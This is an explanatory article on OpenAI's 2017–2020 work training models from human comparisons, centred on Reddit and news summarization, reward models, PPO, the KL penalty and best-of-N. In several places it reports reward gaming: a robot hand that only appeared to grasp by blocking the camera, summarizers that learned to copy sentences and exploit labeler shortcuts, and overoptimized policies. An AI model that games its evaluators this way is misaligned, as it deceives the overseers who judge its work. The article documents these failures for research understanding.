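# Summarization as OpenAI's test task for learning from human feedback, 2019–2020

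## How a model is trained on human comparisons

Learning from human feedback is a way of training an AI model on people's judgments of its output. People compare outputs, a second model learns to predict which ones they will choose, and the first model then learns to produce outputs that the second scores highly. In 2019 and 2020, a safety team at OpenAI used summarization to test this method on language models, which write by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) after another. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models to summarize Reddit posts and then tried them on news articles. They did this work in OpenAI's Reflection team, which Paul Christiano led.

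Researchers usually fitted a language model to a task by collecting examples that humans had written and adjusting the model until it gave those examples a high probability. This trains the model to imitate human text. OpenAI's researchers wanted text that people judge to be good, and imitation falls short of that goal for three reasons.

The first problem with training a model to predict human-written text is that the training objective does not distinguish serious errors from trivial ones. The model is penalized for giving the human's next word a low probability, whether the word it ranks higher is a harmless synonym or part of an invented fact. The second problem is that the model has to spread its probability over all the examples, including careless ones. The third is that the model always continues human-written text during training but continues its own text afterwards, so an early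 mistake produces text unlike the training examples, which leads to more mistakes. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that changing how one samples from the model can help, though some sampling methods produce repetition. OpenAI added in its public account of the project that a model trained to predict what a human would say may make up facts when it is unsure.

ROUGE, the standard automatic score for summaries, had a similar weakness. It measures word overlap between a summary and a reference summary, the human-written one that comes with the dataset. Its common versions are ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words, ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words the two texts share in order. If the reference reads "the dog bit the man", then "the man bit the dog" gets a perfect score on ROUGE-1 and matches three of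 the four word pairs on ROUGE-2.

An extractive summary copies sentences from the source, while an abstractive one puts the content into new words. Lead-3, the simplest extractive baseline, copies the first three sentences of the source.

### From simulated robots to language

Before the method was used on summaries, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied it to Atari games and simulated robots. The method builds on reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself to get more of it. This works well when somebody can write down the reward, such as a game score. Nobody knows how to write one for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, and an agent trained on a rough substitute may earn the reward without doing the job.

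An agent may need thousands of hours of experience, so asking a human for the reward at every step would take far too long. OpenAI and its partner DeepMind instead trained a neural network to supply the reward. A person watched two clips, each one to two seconds long, and said which was better. The network, which DeepMind (2017) called the "reward predictor", learned to give higher total rewards to the clips people chose, and the agent trained on its output. The human comparisons, the network's training and the agent's training all ran at the same time.

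On eight simulated robotics tasks, the agents came close to the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward, using 700 human comparisons per task. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed. With 5,500 comparisons, the agents learned a good deal on most of the games but never got past the first level of Qbert. The best-known result is a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot, which took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, which produced a less elegant flip.

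Christiano and colleagues asked people for comparisons rather than scores because they found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily. On the robotics tasks, predicting comparisons also worked much better than predicting scores, probably because the size of the true reward varied so much from one situation to another.

Two failures from 2017 matter for the later work. In one, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The method could teach the hand only as well as the evaluators could judge what it was doing. The other failure occurred when the team collected all its comparisons at the start of training. On Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so it repeated the same rally endlessly. The reward predictor had been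 trained only on early behaviour and was of little use once the agent's behaviour changed. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people have to keep giving feedback while the agent learns.

OpenAI applied the method to text two years later. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) argued that people often express complex information about their values in language, so a method confined to simulations would be of limited use. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes the aim as bringing safety techniques closer to "machines talking to humans". It also names two proposals that depend on language: amplification, in which a person answers hard questions with the help of AI assistants, and debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. The 2019 team tried the method on four language tasks,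 including two summarization tasks on which the models learned mostly to copy. The 2020 project kept the general design but changed the models, the data collection and some of the algorithm.

### Pretraining, imitation and comparisons

The 2020 pipeline begins with pretraining. The team used models in the style of GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of that year, and ran its human-feedback experiments at two sizes, 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). These models learned to predict the next token in a mixture of web pages, books and Wikipedia totaling 200 to 300 billion tokens. A pretrained model can already produce a rough summary if its input begins with a few examples of good ones.

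The next step is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns by imitation. The TL;DR ("too long; didn't read") dataset pairs Reddit posts with short summaries written by the people who posted them. After filtering, 123,169 posts remained, each with a reference summary of 24 to 48 tokens. The team trained the pretrained models to predict these summaries and called the result the supervised baseline. This baseline produces the first summaries for people to judge, and it is the starting point for both the reward model and the final policy, the reinforcement-learning term for the model that acts, which here means the model that writes the summaries. It is also the baseline that models trained with human feedback have to outperform.

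For each post, the team then drew summaries from several sources, including the current policy, the supervised baseline and the reference summaries. They sent these in pairs to paid labelers, who picked the better summary in each pair. The published dataset contains 64,832 such comparisons.

Stiennon and colleagues alternated between sending labelers a large batch of comparisons and retraining on everything collected so far, whereas the 2019 team had collected comparisons of its summaries live during training. Unlike in the arrangement that failed on Pong, feedback still followed the policy as it changed, though in larger steps than with live collection. Stiennon's team trained the first reward model on 10,790 comparisons, all involving an early supervised baseline. For the last one, they added thousands of comparisons between summaries by policies trained against the previous reward model.

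### The reward model

The reward model turns these choices into a score. It starts as a copy of the supervised baseline, and the team adds one new layer that outputs a single number instead of a next-token prediction. Call that number r(x, y), where x is the post and y the summary. For each comparison, training tries to make the following quantity small:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_preferred) − r(x, y_rejected))

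Here y_preferred is the summary the labeler chose and y_rejected is the other one. The logarithm is natural, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The model's prediction depends only on the gap between the two scores. With a gap of zero, each summary has a predicted 50% chance of being chosen, and with a gap of 0.5, the higher-scoring summary has a predicted 62% chance (odds of e^0.5, or about 1.65 to 1).

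| Gap in score | Predicted chance that the labeler picks the higher-scoring summary | Loss if the labeler does | Loss if the labeler does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |

The last two columns show how the model learns. The loss is small when a confident prediction is right, and training changes the model little. If a confident prediction is wrong, the loss is large and training pushes the two scores strongly toward each other.

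Christiano and colleagues had used the same rule in 2017, except that they summed the reward over the length of a clip. The rule is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for deriving scores from pairwise choices. Christiano's team compared it to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win. Their formula, unlike the 2020 one, also included a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people still make mistakes when the right answer is obvious.

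In the 2019 version, labelers picked the best of four texts, which spread the effort of reading the source over more options. The predicted chance that a labeler picks a given text is e^r for that text divided by the sum of e^r over all four. If one text scores 0.5 and the other three score 0, the predicted chance for the first is 35%, compared with 25% for a random guess. With two texts, the formula reduces to the one above.

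The loss depends only on the differences between scores, so their absolute level is arbitrary. Adding 10 to every score would not change any prediction. Stiennon and colleagues fixed the level by shifting the scores so that reference summaries average zero. A summary with a score of 0.5 is then, by the reward model's estimate, half a point better than the average reference summary.

### PPO and the KL penalty

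The reward model let the team train the policy without asking a human to judge each summary. The team used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. The policy started as a copy of the supervised baseline. In each episode, it read a post, wrote a summary token by token, and received a score from the reward model once the summary was complete. Each main run lasted a million episodes.

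Each summary gets a single score at the end, which doesn't show how much each of its roughly forty tokens contributed. PPO therefore uses a value function, which estimates the final score from an unfinished summary. If the actual score is higher than the estimate, PPO makes the tokens that led to it more probable, and if it is lower, less probable. In 2019 the policy and the value function shared one network. The 2020 team separated them because updates to the value function could damage the pretrained policy early in training, and the separate networks reached higher reward.

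This stage needs posts but no reference summaries, so the team could use a larger pool of 287,790 posts that it had not filtered by summary quality. The policy also now trains on text it has written itself, which bears on the third weakness of imitation.

The policy does not maximize the reward model's score alone. The full reward is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π_RL(y|x)/π_SFT(y|x)]

π_RL(y|x) is the probability that the policy being trained assigns to summary y for post x, and π_SFT(y|x) is the probability under the supervised baseline. The number β sets the weight of the deduction. Suppose the policy has become 1,000 times as likely as the baseline to write a certain summary. The natural logarithm of 1,000 is 6.9, so with β = 0.05, the value in both main runs, the deduction is 0.35. The reward model has to score the summary at least that much higher to offset the deduction.

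The average of this log ratio over the summaries the policy writes is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution has moved from the baseline's. It is given here in nats, and each nat corresponds to a factor of e, about 2.7, in the ratio. The final 1.3-billion-parameter policy was 18 nats from its baseline, which lowers the reward by 0.9 at β = 0.05. The 6.7-billion-parameter policy was 14 nats from its baseline, which lowers the reward by 0.7.

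Eighteen nats is a factor of about 66 million for a whole summary. Spread over 48 tokens, it makes each token about 1.5 times as probable as before. A distance of 250 nats corresponds to a factor of about 180 per token and would subtract 12.5 from the reward at the same β. To offset that penalty, the reward model would have to predict that labelers will choose the new summary by odds of more than 250,000 to 1. The team did produce a policy at that distance in its experiment on overoptimization, but it varied β across those runs, so the 12.5 is a calculation rather than a recorded penalty.

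Stiennon and colleagues give two purposes for the penalty. It keeps the policy from settling on a single way of writing, because a policy that puts all its probability on one kind of summary raises the ratio and incurs a larger penalty. It also keeps the summaries close to the kind the reward model was trained on, for which its scores are meaningful. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues had also relied on the penalty to keep text coherent and on topic when they trained a model to continue stories in a cheerful style and asked labelers only about the style.

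How far the policy moves depends strongly on β. In three runs of the 1.3-billion-parameter model against the same earlier reward model, the distance was 3.8 nats at β = 0.10, 9.4 at 0.07, and 19.0 at 0.05, so halving the penalty increased the distance fivefold.

A perfect optimizer would give each summary its baseline probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the total is 1. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) restates this exact result. If the baseline is equally likely to produce two summaries whose scores differ by 0.5, then at β = 0.05 the higher-scoring one becomes e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely as the other. Yet the reward model predicts that only 62% of labelers would choose it. PPO may not reach this optimum in a million episodes, but a small β still pushes it to turn slight predicted preferences into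 near-certain choices, even where the predictions are wrong.

### Best-of-N

The reward model can also be used without reinforcement learning. In a much simpler method, best-of-N, the team sampled N summaries of a post from the supervised baseline, scored them all with the reward model, and kept the one with the highest score. This method leaves the baseline unchanged but requires generating N summaries each time one is needed.

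Choosing the best of several still changes the distribution of what comes out, so best-of-N has a KL divergence from the baseline too. Stiennon and colleagues calculated it with the formula

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

The formula follows from ranking all the summaries the baseline might write by score, from u = 0 (worst) to u = 1 (best). A single random sample is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. The probability density of the best of N samples at u is N·u^(N−1) times that of a single sample. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over best-of-N samples, which is log N plus (N − 1) times the average of log u. The average of log u is −1/N, so the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N.

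Best-of-N gives 1.2 nats for N = 8 and 5.2 nats for N = 512. Because the growth is logarithmic, matching the 18 nats of the final 1.3-billion-parameter policy would require sampling about 180 million summaries for each post.

Stiennon and colleagues found that when a best-of-N policy and a PPO policy reached the same average reward, labelers rated their summaries about equally, although the PPO policy had moved farther from the baseline. Distance from the baseline, in nats, is useful for comparing one PPO run with another but is a poor guide to quality across the two methods.

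Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is an upper bound on the KL divergence, not the exact value, as a number of papers had assumed. Their counterexample is a model that can give only two answers, each with probability one half, one of which scores higher. As N grows, best-of-N becomes nearly certain to return the better answer. It can at most return that answer every time, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats. The formula grows without limit and already gives 1.2 nats at N = 8.

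The derivation above goes wrong for such a model because it treats the positions as a continuous range, but the model keeps giving the same answer. Beirami and colleagues show that the error is at most 2N(N − 1) times the probability that two independent samples are identical. For N = 8, the error is guaranteed to be below 0.1 nats if two samples are identical less than about once in 1,100 tries. For N = 512, the same guarantee requires less than about once in five million. OpenAI sampled whole summaries of several dozen tokens with a fair amount of randomness, so exact repeats were probably rare and its figures are probably close. The formula can be badly off for short answers, or for a model that nearly always writes the same thing.

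## The 2019 attempt, which taught models to copy

Ziegler and colleagues used the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Two of their four tasks were style tasks, in which the model continued a passage from a book in a particular style. The other two were summarization tasks, one on Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset and one on CNN/DM, which pairs CNN and Daily Mail articles with the highlights the two sites published beside them. The team bought its human judgments, each a choice among four outputs, from Scale AI, a data-labeling company.

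The team had first asked labelers to rate outputs from 1 to 10, but gave this up. Two careful labelers often used the scale differently, and ratings drifted as the model's outputs changed during training. When most ratings were 7 or 8, a careless labeler could also pass the quality checks with a simple strategy.

### The style tasks

In the style tasks, the model read 32 to 64 tokens from a book and wrote 24 more. Labelers picked the happiest continuation in one task and the most vividly descriptive in the other. Five thousand comparisons were enough for both. On 1,024 test passages, each judged by three labelers, the majority preferred the trained model to the untuned GPT-2 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description. Training on 20,000 comparisons instead made little difference. Labelers preferred the 5,000-comparison model to the 20,000-comparison one 48% of the time for happiness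 and 47% for description.

The team also tried the method with a simulated labeler, a classifier that had learned from Amazon reviews to tell positive text from negative. A smaller GPT-2 needed 20,000 to 60,000 simulated choices to do nearly as well as a model trained directly on the classifier's score. Without the KL penalty, the policy wrote the same string of repeated words for every opening. In 77% of passages, labelers preferred a model trained on 5,000 human choices to one trained on the classifier.

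A bug in one training run showed how closely a policy could follow its labels. A code change reversed the sign of the reward, so the model learned to write what labelers liked least. Reversing the reward alone would normally have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, and the text stayed fluent. The instructions told labelers to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote only that, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and found the problem only after training had finished. They suggested a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord to let any labeler stop a training run that had gone wrong.

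### Summaries made of copied sentences

The summarization tasks used far more data, with 60,000 four-way comparisons and two million training episodes for the main models. The team cut each article or post to 500 tokens and showed labelers summaries of 55 to 75 tokens. The main models started from untuned GPT-2 and never trained on reference summaries. For comparison, the team also trained a supervised baseline on the reference summaries, and a combined model that started from this baseline and then learned from human feedback.

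| Model | New sentences, CNN/DM | New sentences, TL;DR | Accurate summaries, CNN/DM | Accurate summaries, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned GPT-2 | 91.7% | 96.3% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Supervised baseline | 83.6% | 96.9% | 19 of 30 | 8 of 30 |
| Supervised, then human feedback | 69.6% | 94.0% | 20 of 30 | 11 of 30 |
| Human feedback only | 2.5% | 29.0% | 29 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| Reference summaries | 96.7% | 98.9% | | |

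On CNN/DM, about one in twelve of the untuned GPT-2's summary sentences appeared in the source. After training on human feedback, 39 in 40 did. Some earlier summarizers had a special mechanism for copying, but this model had none and learned to copy from the labels.

The researchers judged accuracy themselves, counting a summary as accurate if the source supported every statement in it. Thirty summaries per model is a small sample, but the rise from 6 accurate summaries to 26 or 29 is too large to be chance. The models that paraphrased often made false statements by swapping names or joining parts of different sentences.

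A copied summary can be accurate and still omit the main point. Ziegler and colleagues print a Reddit post whose author enjoyed the early seasons of a television series but thought the seventh was terrible. The reference summary goes through the seasons and ends with that verdict. The supervised baseline's summary was "10/10 would watch again". The human-feedback model skipped the post's first sentence ("It really does.") and copied the next four, which praise the early seasons and a favourite character. A reader of that summary would think the author recommended the show.

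The model copied selectively. On CNN/DM, 77.6% of its summaries began with the article's first three words, but only 1.4% did when those words contained a colon, which usually marked a label such as "Winner:". On TL;DR, the rate fell from 28.3% to 0.2% for posts that opened with "hi", "hello", "so" or similar words. The team called its models "smart copiers" for this reason, but could not attribute the behavior to the reward model because GPT-2 also skipped such openings without fine-tuning.

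### ROUGE and the labelers

Labelers also compared the models directly on 1,024 texts from each dataset, with three labelers voting on each pair of summaries. The table shows how often the majority preferred the main human-feedback model to each alternative. It also gives the average of ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L.

| Alternative | Labelers preferred the human-feedback model, TL;DR | Same, CNN/DM | Alternative's average ROUGE, TL;DR | Same, CNN/DM |
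|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned GPT-2 | 96% | 91% | 10.6 | 20.6 |
| Supervised baseline | 97% | 80% | 11.9 | 31.1 |
| Supervised, then human feedback | 80% | 74% | 12.5 | 31.6 |
| Lead-3 | 45% | 40% | 11.8 | 31.6 |
| Reference summaries | 96% | 84% | | |

The human-feedback model, trained on 60,000 comparisons, had average ROUGE scores of 11.2 on TL;DR and 28.7 on CNN/DM, below the supervised baseline on both. The combined model had the best ROUGE scores of the models trained, but labelers clearly preferred the human-feedback model, which copied from the text. They liked lead-3, the first three sentences of the text, slightly more than the human-feedback model.

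Ziegler and colleagues report gains from more labels on both datasets, but more labels did not always produce better results. On CNN/DM, a model trained on 15,000 comparisons had a higher average ROUGE (29.6) than the one trained on 60,000. On TL;DR, labelers preferred a model trained on 30,000 comparisons to one trained on 60,000 60% of the time. Results varied considerably between training runs, and repeating runs with human labelers was expensive, so small differences in these tables mean little.

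The conflict between ROUGE and human choices also appeared among raters outside OpenAI. In the same month, *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) described a reward for CNN/DM summaries learned from a much smaller set of human judgments. These were existing ratings of 2,500 summaries of 500 articles. Each article had five summaries, the reference and one from each of four automatic systems. Five crowd workers had rated each summary on a three-point scale.

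ROUGE matched these ratings poorly. The rank correlation between ROUGE-1 and the human scores was 0.29, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Böhm and colleagues called a summary good if it averaged at least 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1 and ranked among the top two of its five. Only 39% of the summaries that ROUGE-1 identified as good met this definition. The best learned reward reached a correlation of 0.51, and 56% of the summaries it identified as good met the definition, without using a reference summary. It ran the article and the summary through BERT, an earlier language model from Google, and a small network trained on BERT's output. The reward performed best when the team turned the ratings into pairwise choices, up to ten per article, and fitted them with the Bradley-Terry rule that OpenAI used.

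Böhm's team then used the reward to train two summarizers:

- The first copied sentences. Five people rated its summaries of 30 articles at 2.52 out of 3 on average, against 2.27 and 1.66 for two existing systems.
- The second chose sentences and then reworded them. On 20 articles, three people gave it 2.20, against 1.75 for the same system trained on ROUGE. Its ROUGE-1 score was lower, 39.2 against 40.9.

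These evaluations are small, but like OpenAI's, they suggest that training a model on human judgments can produce summaries that readers prefer even though they score worse on ROUGE.

Neither of these systems could have failed as OpenAI's did, because the learned reward only influenced which sentences they extracted. A separate component, which the reward did not train, did the rewording and introduced errors that plain copying avoids. For example, one article reported that the boxer Manny Pacquiao had promised to be on time after his opponent Floyd Mayweather was late, but the summary attributed the promise to Mayweather. The copying system also received a bonus for each of the article's first three sentences it selected. The researchers chose the size of the bonus by reading the system's output at several settings. They thus added by hand a preference for opening sentences, which OpenAI's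 models could learn from their labelers.

### Collecting comparisons during training

The 2019 team collected its comparisons in two ways. In offline collection, labelers judged only samples from the untuned GPT-2, and the reward model stayed fixed while the policy trained. In online collection, labelers kept judging the policy's latest outputs as it trained. The team retrained the reward model 19 times during each online run and paused the policy's training whenever labels fell behind schedule. Three quarters of the labels beyond the initial batch were due by the middle of the run.

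The team collected comparisons online to avoid the failure seen on Pong in 2017, where the reward predictor went out of date as the agent changed. In the style tasks, labelers split almost evenly between models trained online and offline. In summarization, they preferred the online models. Ziegler and colleagues report this preference on TL;DR as 71% in their introduction but 64% in their results table, which lists 65% for CNN/DM. The offline model often wrote inaccurate summaries. Its average ROUGE was three points lower on CNN/DM, a gap the team thought might be mostly noise, and 0.1 points lower on TL;DR.

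Even so, the team planned to give up online collection. Labeling, reward-model training and policy training all ran at the same time, so a bug in one could ruin the whole run, and each part was hard to test alone. Quality control suffered most because labels had to come back within about 30 minutes, according to OpenAI. By the time Scale identified a careless labeler, the reward model might already have trained on that person's labels.

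Scale checked its freelancers by mixing in test questions on which several trusted labelers had agreed. These questions used samples from the untuned GPT-2, so they looked like the other questions at the start of training, but a labeler could tell them apart once the policy had changed. The checks were therefore weakest when the model was writing the copied summaries that most needed checking. A labeler could have answered the test questions carefully and hurried through the rest, although the team reports no evidence that anyone did.

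The team's solution was to collect labels in batches, as the 2020 project then did. Labels could then take much longer to arrive, leaving time to check them. The 2020 project also supervised its labelers much more closely.

Ziegler and colleagues believed that poor data quality had limited their results, and that online collection had made the quality worse. Their experiments did not test this directly. They had expected online collection to be crucial, so they gathered even the offline labels under the same fast-turnaround rules. The offline results therefore don't show how much it would have helped to collect labels more slowly and check them better.

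### What the labelers were choosing

The team gave two explanations for the copying. One is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. The team had instructed labelers to reject summaries containing information that was not in the text or, on CNN/DM, quotations that did not appear there word for word. It gave no instruction against copying. The untuned GPT-2 sometimes copied, and those summaries were accurate, so labelers chose them and training made copying more common. On this account, the problem was the instructions, which the labelers had followed.

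This does not explain why labelers preferred copied text to the human-written reference summaries, which the researchers considered accurate. Labelers chose the human-feedback model over the references by the wide margins in the table above, and they chose lead-3 over the references 97% of the time on TL;DR and 89% on CNN/DM. OpenAI reported that the researchers disagreed with these choices because they thought the references captured the overall message better. The second explanation is that labelers wanted to work fast and used a shortcut, which OpenAI described as "if the summary copies, then select it." Checking whether a sentence appears in the text is much quicker than working out whether a paraphrase is true.

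The evidence for the shortcut is indirect, and the reference summaries were worse than the researchers acknowledged. One Reddit reference in their samples reads, in full, "Emma music gud yes very love magic". A labeler who wasn't using a shortcut could still prefer several clear sentences from the post. When Stiennon and colleagues re-examined CNN/DM in 2020, new labelers also preferred lead-3 to the references, and this time the researchers mostly agreed with them. They examined 20 cases in which labelers had rated lead-3 at least three points higher on a seven-point scale. In 13 of them the reference left out a key point, often because the highlights were written for people who had already seen the headline, and in 10 it contained information that was not in the article. Lead-3 was also about 50% longer, which helped it cover more, although it stayed slightly ahead after an adjustment for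 length. Some of the 2019 labels that looked like mistakes were probably fair judgments of poor references.

The agreement figures weakly support the idea that labelers shared a shortcut. Two researchers answered each of 100 questions that five labelers had also answered. On TL;DR, two researchers picked the same summary out of four about 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. For agreement between researchers and labelers, Ziegler and colleagues give 46% in the main text but 38%, plus or minus 5, in the appendix, where 46% is the rate between two labelers. The main text's figures seem to come from the wrong row, since its figure for the happiness task also matches the appendix's rate between labelers. If the appendix is right, labelers agreed with one another on summaries somewhat more often than with the researchers, as one would expect if they shared a standard of their own. However,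 the margins of error nearly overlap, and all the summaries in this check came from the untuned GPT-2, which rarely copied.

Even the researchers disagreed on about two choices in five. Each of the four summaries might have a different fault, and a labeler had to decide whether a missing point was worse than a clumsy sentence or a small error. The disagreement also made careless work hard to spot, since a careful labeler could easily give an unexpected answer. The team suggested asking labelers to describe what was wrong with a summary or to correct it, because two people who disagree about which fault is worst may still agree that both faults are real.

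The final evaluation could not show whether the summaries were good, because the labelers who judged them came from the same Scale workforce whose choices had trained the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues called this "perilous", since a model could score well by exploiting quirks in how the labelers worked. The labelers preferred the model's summaries to the TL;DR references 96% of the time, which shows that the reward model had learned their preferences and that the policy had learned to produce summaries that it scored highly. But the labelers were not judging summaries by the researchers' standard, and more training on the same kind of labels would not have corrected that.

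## Why OpenAI chose summaries, and what the labels cost

By the researchers' own standard, OpenAI's 2019 models did well on the style tasks after 5,000 comparisons and badly on summaries after 60,000. For its next project, the team dropped the style tasks and kept the summaries. The researchers explained that summaries are hard to evaluate because no formula can measure how good one is. They did not say that summaries are also cheap to label, on the grounds that almost anyone can read two and pick the better one, and their account of the labeling contradicts much of that idea.

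### The reasons in the paper

Stiennon and colleagues wanted to train language models on objectives closer to what people want, and they chose summarization as a way to make short-term progress. Researchers had long worked on the task, and because it is subjective, the team believed that a summary's quality would be difficult to measure without human judgments. They cite four earlier papers that had criticized ROUGE and similar scores for matching those judgments poorly. The current text is a 2022 revision, but both reasons for choosing summarization were already in the 2020 version for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. In its public account, OpenAI repeats the point about human judgment and adds that it wanted to see whether human feedback could improve its models on useful tasks. One of the 2019 tasks, continuing a novel in a cheerful tone, was not obviously useful.

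The researchers don't explain why summarization's long history helped, but their experiments suggest that it let them check whether their supervised baseline was strong. Beating a weak baseline would have shown little about human feedback. Earlier work had produced large datasets with reference summaries, and there were published scores for systems trained on them. The team's 6.7-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned on CNN/DM, got a ROUGE-1 score of 42.5, compared with 42.0 for the best abstractive system of mid-2019 and 43.5 for T5, a large model from Google.

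A year earlier, Ziegler and colleagues had said they were motivated by language tasks that have too few examples to imitate, or none, and for which any reward a programmer can write is a poor substitute for the real goal. Summarization meets the second condition but not obviously the first, because Reddit users and news editors had already written huge numbers of summaries. These summaries helped in testing the method, however, because they let the team compare learning from human judgments with ordinary imitation on the same texts.

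Stiennon and colleagues write that when summarization models make up facts, the mistakes are "fairly low-risk and easy to spot", because a reader only has to look at the original article. They don't give this as a third reason for choosing summaries, though it would be a sensible one. Their safety argument is that more capable systems with more important jobs will probably make subtler and more dangerous mistakes, and they wanted techniques that would help by then. Their example of a riskier task is driving, where they think imitating human drivers may be substantially less safe than optimizing for what people prefer.

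The team chose summarization, a task that no formula can evaluate correctly but people can. Stiennon and colleagues call it "fairly straightforward" to decide what makes a good summary, compared with tasks on which people might disagree about how a model should behave. They left tasks that people cannot easily evaluate for future work. OpenAI's example was questions whose answers would take a person a lot of research to verify.

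The researchers list dialogue, translation, question answering, speech synthesis and music generation as other tasks where people can compare samples and the method could therefore apply. They do not explain why summarization was better than any of these. Translation, for instance, also had a long history and an automatic score, BLEU, that earlier researchers had used as a reward. A labeler needs to know two languages to check a translation but only one to check an English summary, though the researchers do not mention this practical difference.

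### What the researchers said afterwards

Later first-hand accounts explain the move to language much better than they explain the choice of summaries. Christiano told TIME that the project on games and simulated robots had used the two areas where reinforcement learning already worked best. After it succeeded, the next step was to try models that were "more interesting or realistic", by which he meant language models. That reason applies just as well to the style tasks as to summarization.

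Long Ouyang and Ryan Lowe, two of the 2020 researchers, came closer to explaining the choice of summaries in *ChatGPT and InstructGPT*, a 2023 episode of the podcast Deep Papers. They were interviewed about InstructGPT, a later OpenAI model trained to follow written instructions. According to the highlights in Arize AI's *OpenAI on Reinforcement Learning With Human Feedback (RLHF)*, Ouyang said that the team had applied the method in earlier papers "in narrower domains to see whether it would work". After OpenAI opened GPT-3 to the public, some of the team thought of applying the same techniques to it. On this account, summarization was a limited task on which the team tried the method before attempting a model that had to do whatever users asked.

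Lowe said that if a model writes terrible summaries, ranking several of them is not very useful, and it is better to let the model imitate some good ones first. He was explaining when comparisons are worth collecting, not why OpenAI chose summarization, but his point shows another advantage of the task. Summarization came with written examples, so the team could start from a model that already wrote passable summaries, without paying anyone to write the examples.

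In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), Christiano explained why he worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) from 2017 to 2020. He was interested in more ambitious schemes, such as having AI systems help people with their evaluations, but most researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought that even the basic strategy of training AI on expensive human evaluations was impractical. He wanted to show that it could work, partly because the ambitious schemes also depend on it. These reasons apply to the whole line of research, not to summaries in particular, but they show that Christiano, who led the team, assumed from the start that human judgments would be expensive.

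### Why news became only a test

Unlike in 2019, the team trained with human feedback only on Reddit posts and used CNN/DM to test the resulting models on a different kind of text. The main reason Stiennon and colleagues give is that very simple copying methods already do extremely well on CNN/DM.

OpenAI's labelers rated summaries of CNN/DM articles for overall quality from 1 to 7. The last column below shows how much the average rating rose with each additional 100 characters of summary length, according to a linear regression.

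| Source of the summary | Average length in characters | Average quality | Rise in quality per 100 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead-3 | 475 | 6.23 | 0.34 |
| T5, fine-tuned on CNN/DM | 316 | 5.92 | 0.30 |
| Reference summaries | 314 | 5.54 | 0.14 |

Copying the first three sentences of the article (lead-3) beat the human-written references by 0.69 points. Some of this gap comes from length, since a longer summary can cover more. To adjust for it, the team estimated lead-3's score at the references' average length. Being 161 characters shorter, at 0.34 points per 100 characters, would lower its score by 0.55 points to 5.68, only 0.14 above the references.

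The size of that adjustment depends on which summaries are changed. If the references are lengthened to 475 characters instead, at their own rate of 0.14 points per 100 characters, their score rises only to 5.77 and lead-3 stays 0.46 points ahead. Length therefore explains about four fifths of the gap by the earlier calculation and about a third by this one, with lead-3 ahead in both.

T5 provides cleaner evidence, because labelers rated its summaries 0.38 points higher than the references even though the two were almost exactly the same length. T5 also copied heavily from the articles. The team measured copying by finding the longest series of adjacent word pairs that a summary and its article share in the same order, then dividing its length by the number of pairs in the summary. The result was 68.8% for T5 and 36.8% for the references.

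The researchers re-examined 20 cases, from a sample of 143 articles, in which labelers had rated lead-3 at least three points above the reference. They found real faults in the references and thought the labelers' written explanations made sense. The instructions had also favoured the references. Editors had originally written the highlights as bullet points, so the team asked labelers to care less about whether the sentences flowed.

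Leaving out these 20 cases would raise the references' score relative to lead-3 by about half a point, which is most of the gap. But this removes only the cases where the references lost by the most. Labelers preferred the reference by a similar margin in 7 of the 143 cases, and leaving those out too would put lead-3 about 0.4 points ahead, by a rough calculation. Bad references explain much of lead-3's success, but probably not all of it.

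Stiennon and colleagues concluded from these ratings that it is unclear why anyone needs a sophisticated model for this dataset. A supervised model that imitated the references perfectly would score no higher than the references do, so it would not beat lead-3 if lead-3 equals them. CNN/DM also had a drawback as a test of human feedback, because a policy could earn excellent ratings by learning to copy the opening sentences, as the 2019 model largely had. Researchers could not tell from those ratings whether the policy could do anything else.

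Reddit posts are less vulnerable to this, because they don't open with the main facts the way news articles do. In one post in the dataset, a woman is anxious about shopping for a wedding dress. A lead-3 summary would consist of her first three sentences, which cover whether she wants advice or just a rant, the date of her engagement, and how hard the planning has been. It would omit what she explains later, that her mother left when she was 14 and that she is afraid of breaking down in front of her future mother-in-law in the shop.

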